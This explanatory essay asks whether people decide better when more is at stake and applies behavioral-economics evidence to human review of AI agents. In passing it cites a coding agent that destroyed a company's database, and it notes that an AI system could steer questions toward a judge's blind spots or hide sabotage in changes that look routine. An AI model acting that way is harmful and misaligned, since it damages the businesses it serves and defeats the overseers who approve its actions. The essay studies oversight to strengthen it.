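# Do people decide better when the stakes are higher, and what that means for oversight of AI

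## What is meant by stakes, decision quality and oversight

Economists and psychologists have long disagreed about whether people make better decisions when more depends on the result, and AI researchers have recently joined the debate. Some colleagues of Richard Thaler, one of the founders of behavioral economics, disliked experiments in which people chose badly. Their usual reply was that people would choose well if enough were at stake. Thaler (1986), in *The Psychology and Economics Conference Handbook*, answered that this was an empirical matter and put the question in its best-known form: "Do people tend to make better decisions when the stakes are high?"

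The answer matters to much of economics, because its standard models assume that people pick the option that is best for them. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues introduce their own experiment with Thaler's question and describe the usual argument. Experimental economists fault psychologists for paying nothing for a right answer, and other economists then fault the experimenters for paying only a couple of hours' wages. If mistakes disappear when the sums are large, the standard models may still hold for mortgages, careers and pensions, and the experiments describe only how people behave when little money is at stake. If mistakes persist, the models are wrong about some of the largest decisions people make.

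Thaler (2016) returned to the stock reply thirty years later in *Behavioral Economics*, his presidential address to the American Economic Association. He granted that people pay more attention when buying a car than when ordering lunch. But the critics usually added that people learn from practice, and he thought this conflicted with their point about stakes, because "the higher the stakes, the less often we get to do something." A household that buys milk twice a week soon learns how much it needs, but nobody gets that much practice at choosing a career or a spouse. In Marginal Revolution's *Do individuals make more rational decisions when the stakes are higher?* (2021), by contrast, an economist holds that people do choose better in most economic decisions when more is at stake, though he is not sure that they marry more rationally than they pick a television show.

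AI researchers also need the answer, because many plans for keeping AI systems safe put a person in charge of the most serious decisions. An overseer, in this sense, is anyone who judges, approves or can stop what an AI system does. *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, calls for humans to keep control of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), "particularly before high-stakes decisions are made." *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, advises companies to pause agents for human review only when an operation is risky, because reviewers who must look at every action end up rubber-stamping them. Both recommendations seem sensible, but they assume that the person will judge well when the stakes are high.

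### Stakes, incentive and effort

Suppose a reviewer at a software company has to approve or reject the changes that an AI coding agent proposes. Most are trivial, such as a corrected spelling on a help page, but occasionally one contains a command that could delete the company's customer database. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports a real case in which the coding agent Cursor destroyed a company's database in nine seconds.

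The stakes of a decision are how much better the outcome is if the decision is right rather than wrong, no matter who is affected. If the reviewer wrongly approves the spelling change, someone spends five minutes undoing it. If she wrongly approves the deletion, the company may lose a million dollars and its customers may lose their records. Stakes are separate from difficulty, since a command to delete everything can be easy to recognize while a harmless change can be hard to follow.

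The incentive is the part of the stakes that falls on the person who decides, in pay, blame or reputation. For the reviewer it may be small. She draws the same salary whether or not the records survive, and the worst she faces is a reprimand or the loss of her job, while most of the damage falls on her employer and on customers she will never meet. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) builds this gap into a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to an AI system and then decide how carefully to check the result. In the model's standard setting, the worker's own gain and loss are 8 and 6 units, and the institution's are 14 and 12. A worker who weighs only her own gain and loss will check less than the institution would like. Adding a modest reward for checking changes the incentive without changing the institution's stakes, and it widens the range of workers who check, though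 it helps some much more than others.

The difference between incentives and stakes matters for reading the evidence because most experiments vary the incentive and call it the stakes. A volunteer playing a doctor or a judge cannot harm a patient or jail a defendant by deciding wrongly. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a study of how researchers pay people in experiments on AI-assisted decisions, warns that money can replace the perceived stakes of the decision as participants' main motive. Such experiments can show how a bonus affects decisions, but concern for other people's losses may affect them differently, and an overseer of AI will mostly be guarding against those losses.

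Incentives can also make the reviewer more cautious without improving her judgment. Suppose the company blames her for every disaster she lets through but never for rejecting a useful change. She can then protect herself by rejecting anything that looks alarming, which reduces her wrongful approvals but increases her wrongful rejections. A count of disasters would include only the wrongful approvals. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out that human oversight can fail in either direction, because people miss faults in a system's output when they trust it too much and overrule correct output when they trust themselves too much.

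Effort is the time and attention that a person spends on a decision. Researchers often measure it by response time, which is crude but easy to record. Effort is different from caring about the result and from being right, though people often treat the three as the same in everyday speech. The reviewer may care a great deal about the database and still skim the command at the end of a long day. Or she may care, read the command four times over twenty minutes, and approve it anyway because she mistakes the live records it deletes for test copies. In the second case, her care and effort made her no more likely to be right than if she had glanced at the command.

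*Stakes and mistakes* (Andersen, Mukherjee and Nielsen, 2021) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to "try harder to avoid significant mistakes when the stakes are high." The advice is sensible, but trying harder does not guarantee better decisions. In a laboratory in Nairobi, Enke and colleagues found that very large bonuses lengthened response times by about 40 percent but barely improved the answers. Similarly, in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy did not raise the overall accuracy of people rating the output of AI systems, although it did seem to help on harder examples. So evidence that people care, or that they slow down, does not show that they make fewer errors.

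### What counts as an error

The error rate is the share of decisions of a given kind that are wrong by an agreed standard, and it depends heavily on that standard. Enke and colleagues chose puzzles with objectively correct answers so that nobody could attribute a mistake to taste. The reviewer's decisions are almost as easy to judge, since an engineer can usually establish afterwards what a command would have done.

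Other kinds of oversight have no such check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Its examples come from alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. One is deciding how reliably researchers can predict, from tests run only in safe conditions, how a model would act where it could do serious harm. Researchers have no answer key for that decision, so they can't simply count the errors.

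Errors can also be random or systematic. Random errors fall in different directions and average out over many decisions, while systematic errors lean the same way each time. If the reviewer misreads one command in ten because her attention wanders, her errors are random, and colleagues can help. If three reviewers each err on 10 percent of commands, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong only 2.8 percent of the time. But if all three believe that the live records are test copies, they will be wrong together, and adding a hundred reviewers with the same belief would not reduce the error.

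Economists once defended their models by arguing that people's errors are random and cancel out. Thaler credits Kahneman and Amos Tversky with refuting this in the 1970s by showing that people misjudge in predictable directions. For instance, most Americans think that gun homicides outnumber gun suicides, presumably because murders come to mind more easily, but there are nearly twice as many suicides. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic error in human judges of AI output.

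However, random error is a bigger problem for an overseer than for an economist. An economist predicting average spending can let one household's overspending offset another's underspending. But a reviewer who approves a command that deletes a database does not make up for it by needlessly refusing a harmless change. Random error is harmless to an overseer only if someone averages it out before the command runs, by asking several people or asking the same person more than once.

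An overall error rate also doesn't show how serious the errors were. Suppose the reviewer handles 1,000 changes in a year and gets 1 percent wrong, and that ten of the 1,000 could destroy the database. Her ten errors might be ten misjudged spellings or all ten of the dangerous commands. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the same British institute, states the problem formally. (Scalable oversight means methods that let people judge the work of AI systems more able than themselves.) The post assumes that a human judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions those are. Even if ε is tiny for the questions people ordinarily meet, an AI system could end up sending the judge mostly questions from that fraction. An overseer's employer therefore needs to know the error rate for grave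 decisions separately.

### Level and slope

Suppose someone does measure the reviewer on the dangerous commands alone and finds that she gets 8 percent wrong. This error rate is a level. It shows that people still make mistakes when the stakes are high, which may well alarm her employer, but it doesn't answer Thaler's question. Answering it requires the slope, which is the difference between her error rate when the stakes are high and when they are low. If she gets 30 percent of the trivial changes wrong, high stakes go with much better judgment, but if she gets 2 percent wrong, they go with worse judgment.

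Writers on both sides often argue from how well people decide at one level of stakes, without comparing it with another. Enke and colleagues note that studies of game shows and real markets generally document biases under high incentives without carefully comparing them with behavior under standard incentives. Such biases show that large stakes don't eliminate mistakes, but large stakes could still make mistakes rarer.

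Slopes are harder to measure, because people who face high stakes tend to differ from people who do not. Rich investors have more to lose from a bad portfolio, but they also differ in education and other ways. Andersen and colleagues got around this by following Danish investors before and after they inherited money from a parent who had died suddenly. With more at stake, the proportion who made one common mistake, holding shares from too narrow a geographical range, fell from 62 to 59 percent. The investors improved slightly (the slope), but most of them still made the mistake (the level).

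High-stakes decisions are also often harder than low-stakes ones, and people get less practice at them. Thaler criticizes economists for assuming that people are as good at deciding how much to save for retirement as they are at deciding how many eggs to buy. To isolate the effect of stakes, a researcher has to keep the task the same and change only the consequences, which an overseer cannot do. If commands that touch the database are rarer and more complicated than spelling fixes, the reviewer may do worse on them even if higher stakes alone would improve her judgment. Feedback may be missing too. In most of science, as Bowkis and colleagues observe, later work exposes earlier mistakes, whereas an overly optimistic assessment of an AI system could lead its developers to deploy it, with catastrophic results, before anyone found the error.

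With more than two levels of stakes, the slope can change as the stakes rise. The invented error rates below show four shapes the reviewer's record might take.

| Decision quality as stakes grow | Spelling fix | Change to a payment page | Command that can wipe the database | A possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 10% | 5% | 1% | She saves her attention for what matters |
| Flat | 10% | 10% | 10% | She has a false belief that effort does not correct |
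| Falling | 10% | 15% | 25% | Fear of the result disturbs her thinking |
| Rising, then falling | 10% | 3% | 15% | Some concern helps her and a great deal hurts |

A researcher cannot reliably tell these apart from an experiment with only two levels of stakes. In the last row, comparing only the first two columns would suggest steady improvement, while comparing only the last two would suggest collapse. Formal theories also differ on how steeply decision quality should rise with the stakes. Logit choice, a model in which the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially as the loss from it grows, predicts one of the steepest rises.

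Even with a rising pattern, expected harm may grow with the stakes. If a bad spelling fix costs $100 and a lost database costs $1 million, the stakes in the first row rise by a factor of 10,000 while the error rate falls only by a factor of 10, so the expected loss per decision rises from $10 to $10,000. Expected harm grows unless the error rate falls by at least as large a factor as the stakes rise.

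How an overseer's decision quality changes with the stakes matters for AI because developers and their customers plan to send people the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm. A person who is careless about spelling can still be a good final check if the quality of their decisions rises steeply with the stakes. If quality stays flat or falls, human approval offers no extra protection on the decisions where these plans rely on it most. Some proposals for showing that an AI system is safe already include the hope that quality rises steeply. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), for example, suggests that human error may be "anticorrelated with the severity of error," so that the remaining mistakes would be inconsequential.

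## What theories of choice predict when stakes rise

The hope that people's remaining mistakes will be minor rests on an economic view of thinking as work. In this view, people find thinking tiring, so they do only as much as the result seems worth, and they do more when more depends on it.

Smith and Walker (1993), in *Monetary Rewards and Decision Cost in Experimental Economics*, applied this view to laboratory experiments. In their account, a person weighs the reward for a better decision against the effort of making it, so a sensible person may accept a mistake that costs only a few cents. They surveyed 31 experiments that varied the reward. In virtually all of them, higher rewards reduced the scatter of people's answers around the predicted one, but the average answer moved closer to the prediction in only several. Higher rewards did more to reduce random error than systematic error.

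*Rewards, Experience and Decision Costs in First Price Auctions* (Smith and Walker, 1993) reports the same pattern within a single experiment. In these auctions the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid, and people usually bid more than would maximize their average earnings. Critics had argued that people overbid because it loses them little money. Smith and Walker multiplied the usual payoffs by as much as 20, so that some people could earn up to $250. The bids became significantly less scattered, but the relation between what the item was worth to people and what they bid hardly changed. Smith and Walker think people overbid because they dislike risk, in which case overbidding isn't really an error.

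### From costly attention to logit choice

The effort theory predicts that higher stakes help, but not by how much. To predict the amount, economists needed a way to measure attention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, took one from communications engineering. Engineers measure information by how much uncertainty it removes. Sims modelled a person as a communication line with finite capacity, which can carry only a limited amount of the available information. Economists call the theory rational inattention because people choose what to notice and what to ignore.

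On Thaler's question, a fixed capacity implies that higher stakes may not improve decisions. Suppose the reviewer of the AI coding agent's changes already takes in as much as she can about each one. If every gain and loss doubles, she has no spare capacity to use, and the best way to use what she has stays the same, so her error rate should not change.

Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* replaces the limit with a penalty. People in the model can learn as much as they like, but their payoff is reduced in proportion to the number of yes-or-no questions they would need to ask to reduce their uncertainty by that much. Higher stakes therefore lead people to learn more, and multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on their choices as dividing the penalty per question by ten.

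Matějka and McKay proved that under certain conditions such a person follows logit choice, a formula that psychologists and economists had already used for decades on other grounds. With two options it is

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(D/L))

where D is the cost of the mistake and L is the noise in the person's choices. In this theory L is the price of information, in the same units as D. When D equals L, the person is wrong 27 percent of the time. When D is ten times L, the person is wrong 0.0045 percent of the time, or about once in 22,000 decisions.

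The formula holds exactly only if the options look equally good before the person examines them. Otherwise people lean toward the one that seemed better at the start, and Matějka and McKay give a more general formula that includes this lean. The lean matters for the reviewer because nearly all the changes she sees are harmless. Suppose one change in 100 is dangerous, and she loses L by rejecting a harmless change and 4L by approving a dangerous one. The simple formula predicts that she will approve 1.8 percent of the dangerous changes. The general formula predicts that she will approve all of them, because danger is so rare that checking isn't worth the effort. If she instead loses 10L by approving a dangerous change, the general formula predicts that she will check but still approve 0.28 percent of the dangerous ones, about sixty times as many as the simple formula predicts for that loss.

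D is also the loss the reviewer herself feels, which combines her incentive with any concern she has for other people. If neither grows with the damage to customers, greater damage won't lower her error rate any further.

### How an error floor changes the result

The expected loss from a decision is the cost of a mistake, D, multiplied by the chance of making it. Under logit choice, the expected loss rises with D until it peaks at about 0.28L, when D is about 1.28 times L. Beyond that point, the chance of a mistake shrinks faster than its cost grows, so the expected loss falls toward zero, and disasters do less harm on average than mid-sized mistakes. If L is $1,000, the reviewer's expected loss per decision is never more than about $280, however much the database is worth.

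This comforting result depends on the error rate falling all the way to zero. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behavior. They modeled the answers with logit choice, but added a 10 percent chance that the person answers at random, because they thought people still make some errors even when one clip is far better. A random answer to a two-way question is wrong half the time, so the error rate in their model can't fall below 5 percent.

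That 5 percent is an error floor, the error rate that remains however hard the person tries. Christiano and colleagues assumed the figure rather than measuring it, and their raters spent only three to five seconds on each pair of clips. A careful reviewer may have a much lower floor. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) also loosens the formula, by letting the person's chance of error follow any pattern.

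The table compares plain logit choice with the version that has a 5 percent floor.

| Cost of the mistake (D) | Error rate, plain logit | Expected loss, plain logit | Error rate with floor | Expected loss with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 27% | 0.27L | 29% | 0.29L |
| 5L | 0.67% | 0.03L | 5.6% | 0.28L |
| 10L | 0.0045% | 0.0005L | 5.0% | 0.50L |
| 100L | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5.0% | 5L |

When the mistake costs 100L, the expected loss with a floor is 5L. This is about eighteen times 0.28L, the most that plain logit choice allows, and it keeps growing in proportion to the stakes. With a lower floor, the expected loss still passes 0.28L, but at higher stakes. If the floor is 0.1 percent, this happens once a mistake costs about 280L, which is $280,000 if L is $1,000. Losing the company's database would cost more than that.

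The two versions are hard to tell apart when little is at stake. At D = L they predict error rates of 27 and 29 percent, a difference that would take thousands of decisions to detect. So if a company tests its reviewers on minor changes and finds that logit choice fits their answers well, it has learned very little about whether their error rate has a floor.

### The break-even condition

Whether people follow logit choice exactly matters less to an overseer's employer than whether expected harm rises or falls with the stakes. Call the stakes S, and suppose that the error rate varies as S to the power −a, so that a larger a means a faster improvement. Expected harm then varies as

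S × S^(−a) = S^(1 − a)

If a is 0.5, a hundredfold rise in the stakes cuts the error rate by a factor of ten, but expected harm still grows tenfold. If a is 1, expected harm stays the same. It falls only when a is greater than 1.

This condition is hard to meet. In the earlier invented example, the reviewer's error rate falls tenfold while the stakes rise by a factor of 10,000, so a is only 0.25.

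Under plain logit choice, a grows with the stakes. It passes 1 when D is about 1.28L and reaches about 10 when D is 10L. With an error floor, a eventually drops back toward zero, because the error rate stops falling while the stakes keep rising.

### Visible flaws and hidden ones

Costly mistakes might be rarer for two reasons. A large difference between two options may be easier to see, and people may put more effort into comparing them when more is at stake. Logit choice doesn't distinguish between these reasons, since economists can derive the same formula from either. The older derivation supposes that people perceive the value of each option with random noise and choose whichever looks better. In this account, they try no harder when the stakes are high, but they seldom mix up two options of very different value. Matějka and McKay's derivation relies on effort instead.

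For the people comparing video clips, worse flaws were probably also easier to see. A robot that falls on its face is much worse than one that walks, and the fall is obvious. But the most damaging command the reviewer sees may differ from a harmless one by a single character in a file path, and that character is no easier to notice when the records are important.

Effort can still help, but only if she has a reason to look harder at that command before she finds the flaw. A warning that the command touches live records might give her one. If the flaw is in what looks like a spelling fix, she will check it only as carefully as she checks spelling fixes. This seems to be the most important weakness of logit choice as a model of oversight, because an AI system's worst mistakes, or its deliberate sabotage, may look routine.

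The standard version of rational inattention leaves this problem out, because it treats every yes-or-no question as equally hard to answer. Finding out whether a command touches live records takes no more effort than finding out whether it is written in English. Dean and Neligh (2018) tested that assumption in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*. They showed 23 people screens of 100 red and blue balls and asked, in effect, whether 50 or fewer were red. A correct answer was worth $10 however many red balls there were, so the standard theory predicts that people will be just as accurate with 50 red balls as with 41. Instead, people made more mistakes near the dividing line, and each extra ball away from an even split raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. Since the reward never changed, the difference came from how easy the answer was to see, but a study that doesn't separate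 visibility from stakes could easily mistake it for an effect of stakes.

People also adjust their effort to the stakes. In another of Dean and Neligh's experiments, 28 people saw screens with either 49 or 51 red balls. They could take a safe payment or choose a second option that paid slightly more if there were 51 and less if there were 49. The gain was so small that counting was hardly worth the effort, and when there were 51 red balls people chose the second option only 28 percent of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option that paid a lot with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This gave people a good reason to look carefully, and when there were 51 red balls they now chose the second option 56 percent of the time. If people's perception were equally noisy whatever the options, adding a third could only have drawn choices away from the other two. Professionals may adjust in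 the same way, as Archsmith, Heyes and colleagues (2021) found with umpires in *The Dynamics of Inattention in the (Baseball) Field*.

### Skill as capital, effort as labor

All these theories assume that higher stakes improve accuracy by increasing effort. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, objected that this leaves out what people already know how to do. They compared making a decision to factory production, with skill as the capital and effort as the labor. The task determines how much of each a good answer requires. They read Smith and Walker's account as including only effort, and as assuming that people already have all the mental skills they need and only have to be paid to use them.

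Sometimes people can substitute skill for effort. Camerer and Hogarth give the example of finding the cheapest route through a network of stops. Someone with no special training can list every possible route and add up the costs, but someone who knows to work backward from the destination can reach the same answer with much less effort. In Smith and Walker's auctions, one session of experience moved people's bids toward the theoretical prediction roughly as much as multiplying their pay by ten.

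In other tasks, extra effort achieves little. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment in which people studied 28 controls that an auditor might look for in a company, then either picked them out of a list or recalled them from memory. In both tasks, people paid for correct answers worked about three minutes longer than people on a flat fee. When picking from the list, they got 16.3 right on average, compared with 15.8 for the flat-fee group. When recalling from memory, they got 12.0 right, compared with 9.8.

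This account suggests where an error floor might come from. If the reviewer doesn't know how the company names its live databases, she can read a command ten times without learning what it deletes. Trying harder brings her error rate closer to its floor, but only more skill or a better tool lowers the floor. High stakes can give people a reason to acquire skill, but Camerer and Hogarth think useful skill takes days or years to build, so the reviewer needs to have it before the dangerous command arrives.

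Skill at one task also doesn't always carry over to the next. In an auction experiment they cite, bidders competed in groups of three for an item of uncertain value. The winner of such an auction tends to be whoever overestimated the value most, and so risks overpaying. With practice, the bidders learned to bid low enough to avoid most of these losses. When the experimenters increased the groups to six, the risk of overpaying grew and the bidders should have bid less, but they bid more. They had learned how to bid against two rivals without understanding why it worked. A reviewer could become very good at routine changes and have the same trouble with an unusual one.

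Camerer and Hogarth also warn that people who lack the right skill may do worse when incentives are stronger. Theories of choking under pressure develop this idea much further.

### Tests of the models

Under logit choice, if a person's noise L stays the same, their error rate at one level of reward determines their error rate at every other level. Experimenters can check this prediction.

McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, tested a version of this in games where two players each choose between two moves and do best by being unpredictable. Raising all the payoffs by the same factor would not change how players behave if they never made mistakes, but players who follow logit choice with constant noise should make fewer mistakes, because each one loses them more money. The data gave "little support" to the logit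 prediction. A game is an indirect test, however, because each player is also responding to the other's mistakes.

McKelvey and colleagues got a significantly better fit when they let players differ in how noisy they were. Suppose an employer has many reviewers, and L is $1,000 for half of them and $100,000 for the other half. If a mistake costs $10,000, the careful half will be wrong 0.0045 percent of the time and the careless half 47.5 percent, so the group will get about 24 percent wrong. Even if every reviewer follows logit choice, the group's error rate falls far more slowly as stakes rise than the formula suggests, because nearly all the errors at high stakes come from the careless half.

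Dean and Neligh ran a more direct test with 52 people working alone. Each screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls, and people had to choose which. Each person did this 50 times at each of four reward levels. A correct answer brought a 5 percent chance of winning $40 at the lowest level and a 95 percent chance at the highest, a nineteenfold increase. There was no time limit, so anyone could have counted the balls and been right nearly every time. People also couldn't go home early by rushing, because everyone had to stay until the last person finished.

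Accuracy rose from 67 percent at the lowest reward to 75 percent at the highest. Every effort theory predicts an increase, but this one is far smaller than logit choice predicts. With the same noise, someone who is wrong 33 percent of the time at the lowest reward should be wrong about once in 700,000 decisions at the highest, whereas these people were wrong once in four. The formula fits both figures only if L, the noise parameter, is about twelve times larger at the highest reward than at the lowest.

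In terms of the break-even condition, a was about 0.09. If a wrong answer had caused harm equal to the reward, expected harm would have grown about fourteenfold as the stakes grew nineteenfold.

Pooling different people could explain some of this, as in the example of the careful and careless reviewers. A few of Dean and Neligh's volunteers were nearly always right even at the lowest reward, while others did little better than chance at any reward. But most of the evidence against the formula remains when each person is compared only with themselves. Out of 221 such comparisons between reward levels, accuracy rose significantly more slowly than logit choice predicts in 66, and significantly faster in only 8.

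A fairer objection is that the sums were tiny. Dean and Neligh paid each person for only one randomly chosen question, so a correct answer was worth about one cent on average at the lowest reward and 19 cents at the highest. People might well respond differently when a thousand dollars or a database of customer records is at stake. But logit choice with constant noise is supposed to hold for small sums too, and it failed badly here.

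In Dean and Neligh's experiment, 81 percent of volunteers gave answers consistent with weighing the reward against the effort of paying attention. In the models that fitted best, people still make this trade-off, but they respond to incentives more slowly and find similar screens harder to tell apart than different ones.

Another of their experiments is more encouraging for oversight. They told 54 people in advance which of two answers was more likely, with a probability of up to 85 percent. The standard theory predicts that many of these people would stop looking and always give the likelier answer, as the reviewer does when danger is rare. Only about 30 percent of that group did. People may therefore keep checking for longer than the theory predicts, although even a 15 percent chance is much higher than that of most disasters an overseer has to catch.

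## Experiments that raise the pay for a correct answer

Dean and Neligh's volunteers could expect at most about 19 cents for a correct answer, so perhaps they didn't care enough to count the balls. Researchers have tested this kind of explanation for decades by varying how much they pay people for doing the same task well.

Camerer and Hogarth collected 74 of these studies. They took the ones they knew about and added every relevant article that four leading economics journals published between 1990 and 1998. They told readers to treat the result as "an informed essay". The most common finding was that higher pay made no difference to average performance, although it often made people's answers less scattered.

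### Where ordinary pay helps

Pay helped most where people mainly lacked attention or persistence. In one memory experiment, volunteers heard eight pairs such as "3-frogs" and later had to name the noun that went with each number. They got 18 percent right when an answer was worth one cent and 55 percent when it was worth five. Pay also helps when a task is boring. In another kind of experiment, people bet on whether a red or a green light will come on next, and red comes on 60 percent of the time. They would win most often by always betting on red, but they tend to switch between the two, perhaps because always making the same bet is dull. When the bets are worth more, they choose red more often.

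Camerer and Hogarth also describe a wider review by Sarah Bonner and two colleagues, which found that pay often improved performance in detection tasks, such as spotting typing errors, but had essentially no benefit in problem-solving. The reviewer of the AI coding agent's changes does both kinds of work. Noticing one wrong character in a file path is much like proofreading, so a bonus might well help her. Working out what an unfamiliar command will do to a database is problem-solving, and the review gives little reason to expect a bonus to help with that.

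Even within one task, pay may help only some people. In another experiment, paying $2.42 for each correct judgment reduced the share of people making errors from 46 to 41 percent. But among those who had scored well on a psychological test of perception, the share fell from 44 to 21 percent. This fits Camerer and Hogarth's view that effort helps only people with the right skills.

In a few experiments, pay made people do worse. In one, volunteers predicted from students' grades which students had won honors. The experimenters gave them a simple formula and told them that it was right 70 percent of the time and hard to beat. Unpaid volunteers mostly used it and got 66 percent right. Volunteers who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63 percent right. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth warn that many of the harmful effects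 in their review are open to dispute. But an overseer with a reliable automated checker could make the same mistake and overrule it because she is trying hard.

Most of the effects that Camerer and Hogarth found came from paying people something instead of nothing. Studies that multiplied an existing payment by 2, 4 or 20 were less likely to find an effect. Camerer and Hogarth saw little reason to expect very large payments to have much effect, and they noted that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives."

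Gneezy's *Experimental methods*, a 2026 critique of his own field's customs, describes one of the best-known tests of whether paying people improves their decisions. Psychologists had found that people will choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they rejected. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected this inconsistency to shrink when people played for real money, but it didn't. Gneezy also describes his own experiment, in which people answered questions from an IQ test. Those paid a small amount per answer did worse than those paid nothing, while those paid more did better.

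### Pooling the studies

Camerer and Hogarth mostly counted how many studies found an effect, and they recognized a weakness in this method. If pay helps only a little, the effect won't show up in most small studies, and the count will make it look as if pay does nothing. Pooling the data can reveal an effect too small to show up in any one study.

Researchers have now raised the pay for correct answers on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 shillings, but then the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120. The correct answer is 5 shillings, which makes the bat 105.

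*Cognitive reflection test* (Kujal and two co-authors, 2019) pooled 118 studies with 44,558 participants in 21 countries and found that paying people did not affect their scores. *Revisiting the effect of incentivization on cognitive reflection* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) looked only at studies that had compared a paid group directly with an unpaid one, which left 2,836 people, and found that pay raised scores by 0.21 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average paid person did better than about 58 percent of the unpaid ones. Yechiam and Zeif then reanalyzed most of the larger dataset, taking account of how much each study paid, and found a significant effect there too.

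Yechiam and Zeif's direct comparison seems the better evidence, because studies that pay participants may differ in many other ways from studies that don't. So ordinary pay probably improves people's answers on this test slightly.

### The Nairobi experiment

Few laboratories can afford to test very large payments. Enke and colleagues did so by running their experiment in Nairobi in 2019, with 1,236 university students. Students could earn either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130) for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings. Adjusted for local prices, it was equivalent to $2,350 in the United States.

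Each student first answered two questions for no bonus, without knowing one would come later. The experimenters then announced either the small or the large bonus and asked two more questions of a different type. They picked one of these two questions at random and paid the bonus if the answer was right. Afterwards, two-thirds of the students could recall the exact amount on offer.

Six tasks tested four well-known biases, two of them with both an abstract task and a more intuitive one.

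The first bias is base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is to begin with. In one problem, 1 percent of 40-year-old women who attend screening have breast cancer. Mammograms are positive for 80 percent of the women with cancer and 9.6 percent of those without it. Participants have to estimate how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have cancer.

People usually answer far too high, and someone who forgets how rare the cancer is may say 80 percent. Among 1,000 women, 10 would have cancer, and 8 of those would test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 would also test positive. So only 8 of the 103 women with positive results would have cancer, or about 7.8 percent. In the intuitive version of the task, the students saw these head counts and a diagram instead of percentages.

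The reviewer would face the same problem with an automated alarm. If one command in 100 is dangerous, and the alarm goes off for 80 percent of dangerous commands and 9.6 percent of harmless ones, about 92 percent of its warnings are false.

The second bias shows up when people test a rule. Four cards, each with a number on one side and a color on the other, show a 3, an 8, green and brown. A friend who sometimes lies says that every card with an even number is green on the back, and the student has to pick the cards that could show the friend is lying. Many people pick the 8 and the green card, but the green card can't prove the friend wrong whatever number is on its other side. The right cards are the 8 and the brown one. In the intuitive version, the student enforces the drinking age in a bar and has to decide whom to check: someone drinking beer, someone drinking soda, a 16-year-old or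 a 25-year-old. The logic is the same, but most people correctly choose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

Two puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, including the bat-and-ball problem, measured reliance on quick intuition. The last task tested anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to an irrelevant number. The students used a digit of their phone number to generate a starting number near either 20 or 80. They said whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below the starting number, and then estimated the quantity.

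### What a month's income bought

The larger bonus made the students work harder. Those offered it spent about 72 seconds, or 39 percent, longer on each question than students offered the smaller bonus. Response times were almost the same with the smaller bonus as with no bonus.

The table shows how often the students were wrong on the five tasks scored as right or wrong. The error rates come from rounded regression estimates, so some may be off by a percentage point. On the base-rate problems, Enke and colleagues counted an answer as right if it was within 5 percentage points of the correct one.

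| Task | Errors, no bonus | Errors, 130 shillings | Errors, 13,000 shillings | Extra time with the larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 66% | 62% | 52% | 35% |
| Base rates, in percentages | 89% | 89% | 92% | 47% |
| Base rates, in head counts | 75% | 75% | 68% | 52% |
| Card rule, numbers and colors | 88% | 81% | 86% | 30% |
| Card rule, drinking age | 47% | 41% | 38% | 28% |

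Only the Cognitive Reflection Test showed a statistically significant gain from the larger bonus. Errors on that test fell by about 10 percentage points, or 0.2 standard deviations. Yechiam and Zeif found a similar gain from paying people rather than not paying them, but here it took a hundredfold increase in the payment. Successful programs that paid schoolchildren for test results had a slightly smaller effect, raising scores by 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations.

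The anchoring task needs a different measure, which is how far the starting number shifted the students' estimates. Raising the starting number by 10 raised the average estimate by 4.9 with the smaller bonus and by 5.1 with the larger one.

These results fall far short of the break-even condition. If the harm from a wrong answer had grown a hundredfold along with the bonus, the error rate on the Cognitive Reflection Test would have had to fall from 62 percent to about 0.6 percent to keep expected harm constant. It fell to 52 percent, so expected harm would have grown about 84-fold. The larger bonus helped more on this test than on any other task.

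Although the other tasks showed no significant gain, the larger bonus quite possibly helped on the easier versions about as much as it did on the Cognitive Reflection Test. The data are compatible with a gain of up to 14 percentage points on the drinking-age problem and up to 18 on the base-rate problems with head counts, though even a gain of 18 points would have left more than half of the students wrong on those problems. On the two abstract tasks, the data rule out an improvement of more than 3 or 4 points.

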